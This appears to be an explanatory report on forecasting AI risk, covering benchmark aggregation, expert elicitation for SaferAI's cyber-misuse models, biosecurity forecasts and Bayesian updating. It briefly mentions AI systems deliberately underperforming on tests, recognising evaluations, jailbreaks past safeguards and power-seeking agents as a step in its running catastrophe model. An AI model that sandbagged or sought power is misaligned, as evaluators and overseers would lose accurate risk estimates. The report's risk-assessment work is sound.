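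A weighted average suits readiness fairly well, because readiness arguably consists of having things like audits and incident reports in place. But an average can't show that some of these things depend on others, as when a list of incidents is useful only if a regulator acts on it. An average is less suitable for a hidden cause such as M, the power-seeking step in the three-step model. Incidents and expert verdicts are evidence of M, not parts of it, so a forecaster has to work out how probable they make M.

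### Estimating the weights from data

Statisticians have a way to infer a hidden cause without choosing weights by hand. They assume that a latent variable influences all the indicators, then find the values that best explain the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for AI capability, using 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

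score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that also appears in Kwa's timelines model. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives them scores of 23% and 88%. With a slope of 0.5, the scores would be 45% and 58%, so the same difference in capability would be much harder to see. Fitting the formula estimates each benchmark's slope, and so how informative the benchmark is, which Foretell's staff had to judge.

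The combined scale predicts METR's time horizons, another measure of capability, better than most single benchmarks do. It explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. But one number can't describe every ability. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

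This method needs many AI models scored on overlapping sets of tests. Nobody has comparable data for US–China tensions, since there is only one US–China relationship and a few years of relevant history. The fit also captures whatever the indicators have in common, which may not be the intended variable. In Foretell's data from 2020, the shared factor could easily have been the pandemic.

Estimating weights from data doesn't prevent double counting either. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would roughly double its influence on the results without adding any information.

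### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting causes larger errors when a forecaster multiplies likelihood ratios. The expert panel in the running example says "yes" 80% of the time if M is true and 20% of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. One "yes" raises the probability of M from 0.25 to 0.57. Suppose a second, equally good panel also says "yes". If the panels are independent, the ratios multiply to 16, and the odds of M rise from 1:3 to 16:3, a probability of 0.84.

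But the panels may have read the same incident reports. Suppose the second panel repeats the first panel's verdict half the time and makes its own judgment the other half. After the first panel has said "yes", the second will also say "yes" with this probability:

- if M is true: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9
- if M is false: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The second "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and the two together have a ratio of 4 × 1.5 = 6.

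| Second panel | Likelihood ratio of two "yes" verdicts | M | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 16 | 0.84 | 6.7% |
| Repeats the first verdict half the time | 6 | 0.67 | 5.3% |
| Always repeats the first verdict | 4 | 0.57 | 4.6% |

The error grows quickly with the size of the cluster. If five panels all said "yes" and a forecaster treated them as independent, M would rise to 0.997, but it should stay at 0.57 if four of them had just repeated the first.

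Two good indicators of M should usually agree because M influences both, so correlation alone is not a problem. Double counting happens when they would tend to agree even if the forecaster already knew whether M was true, for example because they share a data source or the same event affects both. The remedy, as in the calculation, is to ask how likely the second answer is given both M and the first answer. This becomes laborious for a large cluster, so a modeller may prefer to add the shared influence as a separate variable or keep only one indicator from each source.

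Averages have the opposite weakness. They don't reflect that ten independent signs of tension are more convincing than one. If Foretell had added a fifth metric that duplicated trade, the tensions score would have risen only from 0.63 to 0.68. But a metric that added independent evidence would also have had little effect, because the average of several similar scores is about the same as any one of them.

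### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The automation of AI research matters a great deal in timelines models, but it is too broad for one forecasting question. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking it and its effects. They say that no single metric is a perfect guide and that most are more useful in combination. The metrics include AI systems' scores on research tasks, staff surveys, how researchers spend their time, the number of researchers, and the share of research spending that goes to computing power.

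These indicators may not move together. Test scores may rise faster than productivity, since the tests mostly cover software engineering and leave out much of the ambiguity and coordination of real research. Chan and colleagues treat a fall in the number of researchers as a sign of automation, but a company whose researchers become more productive might hire more of them.

Research may not speed up even if AI takes over much of the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that more automation may be needed just to keep up the current pace. The table shows how four indicators would probably behave in three situations.

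| Indicator | AI speeds up research | AI only makes up for ideas getting harder to find | Companies buy more computing power, and AI does no more of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that staff say AI does | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Computing power's share of research spending | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | Falls faster | Falls at the usual rate | Falls at the usual rate |
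| Overall AI capability | Speeds up | Grows at the usual rate | Speeds up |

An index that gave one point for each sign of faster research would score each of the last two situations two out of four. Readers can tell them apart by the pattern of answers, so anyone who publishes an index should publish the separate forecasts too.

The third indicator comes closest to measuring the effect on research, but it is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their estimates range from no fall to a 50-fold fall. A forecasting question about this indicator would have to specify how to calculate it, or the choice of method could decide the answer.

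Overall capability is easier to track, but faster growth in it has several possible causes. In Ho and colleagues' historical data, the growth rate almost doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They think the rapid progress after September 2024 was probably due to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it.

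They also tested how well their method detects a sudden acceleration in simulated data. With moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. A forecaster who thought there was a 20% chance that progress had accelerated should raise that to about 40%, and would still have to ask whether AI research was the cause.

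Several of Chan and colleagues' metrics would come from AI companies, which makes double counting likely. If a company's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, the results of its surveys on productivity and on the use of AI in major decisions could both be too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that much of the existing evidence is self-reported by researchers whose employers have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. A better cluster would combine one staff survey with a controlled trial run by outsiders, an independent estimate of computing efficiency and a count of researchers based on public sources.

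AI companies hold the most informative records, such as logs of code changes and internal productivity measures. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive metrics to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. If governments published those totals, forecasters could use them to resolve questions without learning any one company's figures.

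## How do misuse-risk models turn test scores into probabilities of harm?

Indicators like these can show how capable AI systems are, but a government deciding whether to allow a new system also needs to know how much harm it could do. Some modellers try to estimate this for misuse, meaning harm that people cause by deliberately using AI for crime, terrorism or espionage. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, published one of the first detailed methods in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

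1. Choose a set of scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into variables.
3. Estimate the variables for a world in which attackers don't use AI.
4. Choose test results that can serve as evidence of how AI changes each variable.
5. Ask experts how each variable would change as AI passes harder tests.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of the total harm.

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

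### Four numbers for each scenario

SaferAI defines a scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, so the team kept only a few, favouring attacks that are already common and that AI seems likely to help with. The nine range from amateur phishing, which tricks people with deceptive messages, to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected damage per year in dollars:

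expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Variable | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% | 1.4 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $240,000 | 1.2 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$24.2 million** | **2.4** |

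No variable rises by more than 40%, but the expected damage more than doubles because the increases multiply. Murray and colleagues calculate each variable's contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its causes. For a simple product, a variable's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the overall ratio. Here the probability of success accounts for about 38% of the increase and each of the other variables for about 21%.

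The probability of success is the most detailed part of each model. SaferAI breaks it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access. It includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. SaferAI then multiplies the probabilities of the steps, as in the three-step model, with each one conditional on the success of the step before.

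The estimates of risk without AI, which SaferAI calls the baseline, come from case studies, law enforcement, government agencies and security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A cybersecurity expert reviews each model. To test whether this review catches mistakes, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities that one expert was checking, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one expert and shows little about how often experts miss unintentional errors.

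The baseline data have large gaps because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks. A kind of attack that has never happened has a baseline of zero, and multiplying that baseline by any increase still gives zero. Baselines will also become harder to find as criminals use AI routinely. Jackson and colleagues point out that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved, and that researchers may eventually have to run trials with recruited participants to measure AI's effect.

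### One test for each variable

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurement of an AI system that a modeller uses to set a risk model's variables. SaferAI considered red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system do something harmful, and uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI. Both are expensive, and the results apply only to the systems tested. SaferAI also considered reports of real incidents involving AI, but these are still too rare. It therefore chose benchmarks, which are cheap to run on every new system.

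It looked for benchmarks that researchers respect and that the best AI systems were far from completing, with realistic tasks that testers could rank by difficulty. It picked two of 24 cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so a language model ranked its tasks in several ways and the team combined the rankings.

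Each variable in a risk model depends on only one of the two benchmarks, which keeps the number of questions manageable. If each benchmark has five levels of difficulty, an expert makes five estimates per variable, rather than the 25 needed to cover every combination of levels on both.

Some variables, such as how well an AI system can deceive people, fit neither benchmark. As a result, the benchmarks provide some of the weakest evidence for amateur phishing, the scenario with the cyber paper's largest estimated increase in risk from the AI systems of the time.

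### Questions for the experts

Experts estimate how likely event Y would be if the attackers used a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that "could perform all tasks up to task X". Y might be a criminal group completing one step of an attack. For the other variables, experts estimate a quantity, such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues define "could perform" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. They also tell experts to think about what else such a system could probably do, so two experts can agree about task X and still have quite different systems in mind.

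SaferAI collects the answers with the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first make estimates alone. They then discuss their reasons in a meeting, which superforecasters led in the cyber study, and make a second set of estimates, again alone. The researchers combine only the second set. For each question, an expert gives four numbers:

- the lowest plausible value
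- the highest plausible value
- a best guess
- how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

Choosing their own confidence level, instead of having to supply a 90% range, is supposed to make experts less overconfident.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The model has ten variables and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had up to 50 questions to answer in each round, for a total of up to 200 numbers.

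Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of difficulty. The researchers also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges.

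### From answers to a range of damage

The next step turns each expert's four numbers into a probability distribution. For probabilities, SaferAI fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For quantities, it uses a related curve called a PERT distribution, which has a lower limit a, a peak m and an upper limit b. Its average is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the curve for damage per attack runs from $100,000 to $900,000 and peaks at $200,000. The mean is $300,000, 50% higher than the most likely value, so a modeller who multiplied the experts' best guesses would underestimate the expected damage.

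A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every variable from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. Using one expert at a time matters because people who worry about one step tend to worry about the next, and mixing their answers would hide this. In the three-step model, suppose one expert puts M, the power-seeking step, at 40% and F, the failure of correction, at 18%, while another puts them at 10% and 2%. The averages are 25% and 10%, the model's original numbers, so mixing the two experts' answers would give an average chance of catastrophe of 2%. But the first expert's own numbers give 5.8% and the second's give 0.16%, which average about 3%.

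The simulation shows how unsure the experts are about average annual damage, but not how much damage varies from year to year. Suppose all the experts agree that an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. The expected damage is then $100 million a year. The simulation would show no chance of that average exceeding $1 billion, even though next year's actual damage has a 1% chance of reaching $10 billion. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such rare, extreme losses separately.

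Forecasting questions can supply the simulation's starting point, which can be a known test score or a probability for each level of difficulty that AI might reach. For example, expected damage might be $15 million at today's level and $24 million once AI can solve the whole benchmark. If forecasters give a 70% chance that AI will reach that level by next year and a 30% chance that it will stay at today's level, expected damage for next year is 0.3 × $15 million + 0.7 × $24 million = $21.3 million.

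### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was the best available in October 2025, which they represented by combining two systems' scores. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of Cybench, and OpenAI's o3 had solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

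Expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the October 2025 capabilities, and the hypothetical system raised it further. Neither amateurs nor skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. None of the four variables explained most of the increase across the scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by top-level states and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell below the baseline. One reason was a judgement that the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was a side effect of using language models to make the estimates, because they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For example, the earlier curve peaks at $200,000 and has a mean of $300,000. If the new curve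 runs from $150,000 to $270,000 and peaks at $210,000, the most likely damage rises by 5%, but the mean falls by 30% to $210,000.

All nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past an AI company's safeguards. That factor should apply only to the damage AI adds, since people would still carry out attacks without AI. In the invented example above, AI adds $14.2 million to a baseline of $10 million. If only 30% of attackers got past the safeguards, expected damage would be about $14.3 million instead of $24.2 million.

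The team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures. The scores are also more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the results for the "best available" AI no longer apply to today's best systems.

### Simulated experts

Human experts would have taken far too long to answer the questions for all nine risk models, so SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. Claude answered each question five times, each time in the role of a different cybersecurity specialist, such as someone who tests companies' defences by attacking them. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

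Both human experts and the language model estimated the variables in the ransomware model for small businesses. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when quantities are multiplied, so if three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times lower. The experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the language model did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

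The language model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, which should be impossible because the more capable system in the question can also do all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may have reflected how relevant each task was to the attack, or that it may have ranked the tasks' difficulty more accurately than they had.

The five simulated specialists agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five people would be, because they all came from the same AI system. Comparisons between scenarios are also less reliable, because the language model may give more cautious estimates for some kinds of attack than for others, and there were no human estimates for the other eight scenarios to check it against.

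Language models sometimes give higher estimates than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading AI systems. In September 2026, the median was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts had given 2% on a similar question.

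The dashboard also links risk to test scores. Each system forecasts the highest score any AI will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If the score reached the 75th percentile of a system's forecast, that system's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 would be about 1.4 times as high. This is a much simpler version of SaferAI's elicitation question, with one score, one outcome and no steps in between.

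AI systems now forecast ordinary events as well as the best people do, but they may not be good at questions like SaferAI's, which are conditional forecasts, often about systems that did not yet exist. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among the field's remaining challenges.

### How finely to divide an attack

SaferAI had to decide how many steps to divide each attack into. Narrow steps are easier to match to a benchmark, and they show where an attack is most likely to fail, which helps defenders decide what to protect. They also make it easier to see what two experts disagree about.

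But splitting a step can leave things out. Suppose an expert gives attackers a 30% chance of getting into a network by any means. A modeller then replaces this with two specific routes that attackers can try independently, with probabilities of 15% and 10%. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.10) = 23.5%

The expert's 30% estimate included routes that the model doesn't list. Modellers can account for unlisted routes by adding an extra probability called a "leak", and a leak of 8.5% would bring the total back to 30%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, which biases their estimates downwards. Experts who estimate narrow steps may also imagine different methods of attack, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

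The team keeps splitting steps until an expert could reasonably estimate each piece. It stops earlier if there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers achieve it. This is sensible because splitting such a step would replace evidence with guesses.

Every new variable may also be correlated with all the others. Jackson and colleagues note that five variables have ten possible pairwise correlations, while ten variables have 45. The ransomware model has ten variables. Most modellers assume their variables are independent, although they rarely have good reason to. SaferAI's method makes each step conditional on the one before, but it ignores some obvious links. For example, if AI made an attack more likely to succeed, more criminals would probably try it.

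The test scores themselves could cause a larger error. If testers fail to get the best performance out of an AI system, or the system deliberately performs badly, every variable that depends on its scores will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that if a model included the probability of this happening, that probability would matter more than any other number in the model.

### A network for testing thresholds

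In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, the paper that recommended Bayesian networks for AI, Krystal Jackson and co-authors start from the decision a regulator has to make, which is whether a threat has crossed a level of risk that should lead to a response, such as a compulsory audit or a pause in deployment. Jackson and colleagues, including researchers from SaferAI, later compared the two methods.

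| | SaferAI's models | Jackson's network |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Expected annual damage from one type of attack | Probability that a threat has crossed a threshold |
| Most detailed part | The steps of an attack | The conditions that together determine the level of threat |
| Defences | Part of the experts' estimates, and assumed not to improve | Separate variables that can change |
| Main difficulty | Each model covers a small part of the total risk | The number of probabilities needed can grow exponentially |

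SaferAI also draws its models as Bayesian networks, but they work in only one direction, from test scores to damage. They cannot show, for instance, how attackers' success in one step should change the estimate for another. A network with complete probability tables could do this, but there is very little data to fill them.

Jackson's approach seems better suited to a regulator deciding whether to act, because it includes the defences a regulator could strengthen. SaferAI's is more useful to a company that wants to know which part of an attack AI helps most. A regulator could also use both by putting SaferAI's damage estimates into a wider network.

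Both methods require someone to decide what level of risk is too high. In aviation, the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. California's law on advanced AI covers risks that could "plausibly" contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which specifies the size of the harm but not its probability.

Even a precise threshold can be ambiguous when experts disagree. Suppose a regulator stops companies from deploying AI agents if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 3%. The two experts in the earlier example give 5.8% and 0.16%, and their average, 2.96%, is just under the limit. But if both are equally credible, there is a 50% chance that the risk is almost twice as high as the regulator allows. The rule needs to specify whether it applies to the average estimate or to the chance that the risk is over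 the limit.

### What the tests leave out

A benchmark stops being useful as a key risk indicator (KRI) once the best AI systems can solve all of it. A system that can barely solve the hardest task gets the same score as one that is far more capable, so the model assigns them the same risk. The modeller then has to find a harder benchmark and ask the experts all the questions again. One alternative is a combined scale like Ho and colleagues', which has no maximum score because researchers can keep adding harder tests. Murray and colleagues plan to explore something similar. But a general scale would be less informative about hacking in particular.

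Harder benchmarks would leave some problems unsolved. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested, that developers can tune systems to do well on a benchmark, and that companies report results in ways that are hard to compare. Even a trustworthy score would measure only what a system can do, not the harm that results. Participants welcomed a trend towards open-ended tests such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are closer to real conditions.

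SaferAI's earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), argues that benchmarks and uplift studies should eventually inform risk models more directly, so that modellers depend less on experts. This will be difficult for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while experts on biological attacks must reason mostly about events that have never happened.

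### Forecasts of biological risk

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how AI would change the risk of an epidemic. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then estimated the same probability under several assumptions about AI and safeguards. This method goes directly from a test result to a probability of harm, without modelling the steps of an attack.

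| Assumption | Median expert's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in virology experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The AI safeguards included measures against "jailbreaks", which get a system to ignore its restrictions. Suppliers of synthetic genetic material would also have to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). If the experts are even roughly right, leaving safeguards out of a misuse model, as SaferAI's cyber models do, could change its risk estimate as much as leaving out the AI.

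Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A modeller who relied on the experts' date would have added the extra risk at least five years late. The conditional forecast did not depend on that date, so it was still usable when the date proved wrong.

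o3's score does not by itself establish that the risk is now 1.5%. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists can give that result at most a 20% chance, because a higher chance would push the overall risk above 0.3%. Participants saw the result as a surprising achievement, and they may have imagined an AI system with many other dangerous abilities. o3 may have reached the score so early because the test was easier for AI than they had thought.

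A later survey fits this explanation. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists at least four months after o3's result. Their median probability of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. This is a reason not to put 1.5% into a risk model just because AI has reached the score, though it is not a clean test of the earlier forecast, because the respondents were different people and safeguards may have improved in the meantime.

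Parry and colleagues also asked about an uplift study, which comes closer to measuring the inputs to a risk model. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI systems and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. The main outcome measured was the share who completed all three of the most important tasks.

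| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all participants | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Systems available in mid-2025 could thus match expert virologists on a written test without measurably helping novices in the laboratory. The percentages correspond to only about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. After forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

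Forecasters then considered a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer AI systems. Their median probability of an outbreak was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of participants succeeded. So they thought a fivefold improvement in novices' success would only roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill. They also thought such a large improvement was unlikely, since they expected about 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

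## How should a forecast change the numbers in a risk model?

The forecasters in the biosecurity survey lowered their estimate of an outbreak after they learned the result of the laboratory trial. A modeller often can't wait for a result like that and has only a forecast of it. A forecast of "yes" is usually weaker evidence than an actual "yes", and it is less obvious which of the model's numbers should change in response.

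### Learning an outcome

When a question resolves, the modeller can use Bayes' rule as before and multiply the variable's odds by the answer's likelihood ratio. In the three-step model, a "yes" from the expert panel raises M, the power-seeking step, from 0.25 to 0.57, and a "no" lowers it to 0.08.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides this kind of learning into two stages. First the probability of the evidence rises to 1, and then other probabilities adjust to it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey says in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that the second stage is correct only if the person now fully believes the evidence and its relevance to everything else has not changed.

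The second condition can easily fail. Suppose the panel says "yes", but its published reasons show that it counted an agent's billing error as power-seeking. The modeller then knows more than the verdict, and 0.57 would be too high.

An event can also be good evidence without resolving a forecasting question. In the ninth LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A modeller who waited for the question to resolve would have ignored strong evidence that a government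 was willing to intervene.

### Learning a forecast

Now suppose the panel has not yet reported. A crowd with a good record gives a 60% chance that the panel will say "yes" if companies have deployed the agents widely, but the risk model implies only 35%. The modeller trusts the crowd and wants the model to match its forecast.

One way to do this is Jeffrey's rule, which extends Bayes' rule to evidence that is less than certain. It keeps the probability of M after each answer and changes only the weight on each answer:

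new P(M) = new P(yes) × P(M | yes) + new P(no) × P(M | no)

new P(M) = 0.6 × 0.571 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.37

The overall chance of catastrophe rises from 0.020 to about 0.030 (0.8 × 0.37 × 0.10). If the crowd's forecast later returned to 35%, M would return to 0.25, so the modeller can follow a forecast that changes every day without counting the same evidence more than once.

The rule gives the right answer if the crowd's information is relevant to M only through the panel's verdict. For example, if a panel member told a journalist how the vote was likely to go, that would be no reason to rethink what a "yes" would show about the agents.

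Forecasters more often have other reasons. They may have read incident reports and concluded that the agents seek power more often than the modeller assumed. In that case the panel's reliability stays fixed (it says "yes" 80% of the time if M is true and 20% if M is false), and M has to rise until the model gives 60%:

0.8 × M + 0.2 × (1 − M) = 0.6, so M ≈ 0.67

The forecasters may instead think the panel will be easier to persuade than the modeller assumed. The worried panel from an earlier section says "yes" 90% of the time if M is true and 50% of the time if it is false. If the probability of M is still 0.25, that panel would say "yes" with a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, which matches the crowd's forecast. In this case, the modeller was wrong about the link between M and the question, and the probability of M doesn't need to change.

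| Why the crowd expects a "yes" | M now | Chance of catastrophe now | M after a "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has news of the verdict | 0.37 | 3.0% | 0.57 / 0.08 |
| It has evidence that the agents seek power | 0.67 | 5.3% | 0.89 / 0.33 |
| It expects an easily persuaded panel | 0.25 | 2.0% | 0.38 / 0.06 |

The same forecast can therefore leave the risk unchanged or more than double it. Jeffrey's rule gives a figure in between, but it assumes that the crowd knows something about the verdict and nothing more about the agents, which will seldom be true when the verdict is years away.

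### Finding out what the crowd knows

The easiest way to choose between these explanations is to read the forecasters' reasons. If they gave none, the modeller can ask them about another indicator of M that doesn't depend on the panel. One of the three candidate questions about M was whether agents would take control of money or accounts in a simulated workplace. Suppose the chance of this is 70% if M is true and 30% if M is false. Under the original model, the chance of a "yes" is 40%. It rises to 57% if the agents are more dangerous than the modeller thought, and stays at 40% if the panel is just easy to persuade.

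If the crowd has only heard about the verdict, the figure is 45%, too close to 40% for one forecast to tell the two apart. The modeller would need to ask about the panel itself, such as whether it would count a described incident in which an agent overspent because of a bug. If all three explanations still seem equally likely, averaging their results gives 0.43 for M and a 3.4% chance of catastrophe.

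Jeffrey's rule becomes awkward with more than one forecast. Suppose the crowd gives a 60% chance of "yes" on the panel question and 60% on the workplace test. Fitting the model to the first forecast and then to the second raises M to 0.43, but it also raises the probability of "yes" on the panel question to 63%, so the model no longer matches the first forecast. The modeller has to keep refitting the model to each forecast in turn until it matches both.

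The rule's safety is disputed even when its condition holds. Its defenders argue that anyone who breaks it would accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. In *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, Trpin (2019) replies that following the rule can foreseeably lead someone astray over a series of uncertain observations, even if none of them is misleading.

The modeller should record which explanation they chose in the model's records, because a "yes" from the panel would mean 0.89 on one explanation and 0.38 on another, as the last column of the table shows. Jackson and colleagues recommend a system for tracking the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them and how confident the modellers are. Most participants at their workshop thought that updating on a fixed schedule was not enough, and that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should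 prompt an update. A large gap between a trusted forecast and the model's own figure also seems a good reason to review the assumptions.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

Governments can change some variables in a risk model, and a modeller may want to know how a new law would affect the risk. The chance of catastrophe if the law passes doesn't measure that effect, because the law and the catastrophe could have a common cause. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer might be yes even if the Democrats would do the economy no harm, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help them win and then continue into 2027.

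In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) write the two quantities as P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)). The first is the probability of Y among the worlds in which X happens. The second is the probability of Y if somebody intervenes to make X happen.

This invented example uses numbers to illustrate Rosenberg and colleagues' point that a new AI law could reduce the risk and still be bad news. In the example, alarming evidence about AI makes the law more likely and also suggests that AI is dangerous.

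| | Alarming evidence appears (30%) | No such evidence (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Catastrophe without the law | 10% | 1% |
| Catastrophe with the law | 6% | 0.6% |

The law cuts the risk by 40% in both columns, but a perfectly accurate forecaster would give a 4.8% chance of catastrophe if the law passes and 1.8% if it doesn't. Learning that the law has passed raises the chance that alarming evidence has appeared from 30% to 77%, and this outweighs the law's benefit. A modeller who treated the difference between these forecasts as the law's effect would wrongly conclude that the law nearly triples the risk.

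To estimate the effect, the modeller has to keep the chance of alarming evidence at 30% whether or not the law passes:

- with the law: 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 0.6% ≈ 2.2%
- without the law: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%

In a Bayesian network, this means deleting the arrows into the law's node, keeping the arrows out of it, and then setting the node to "passed".

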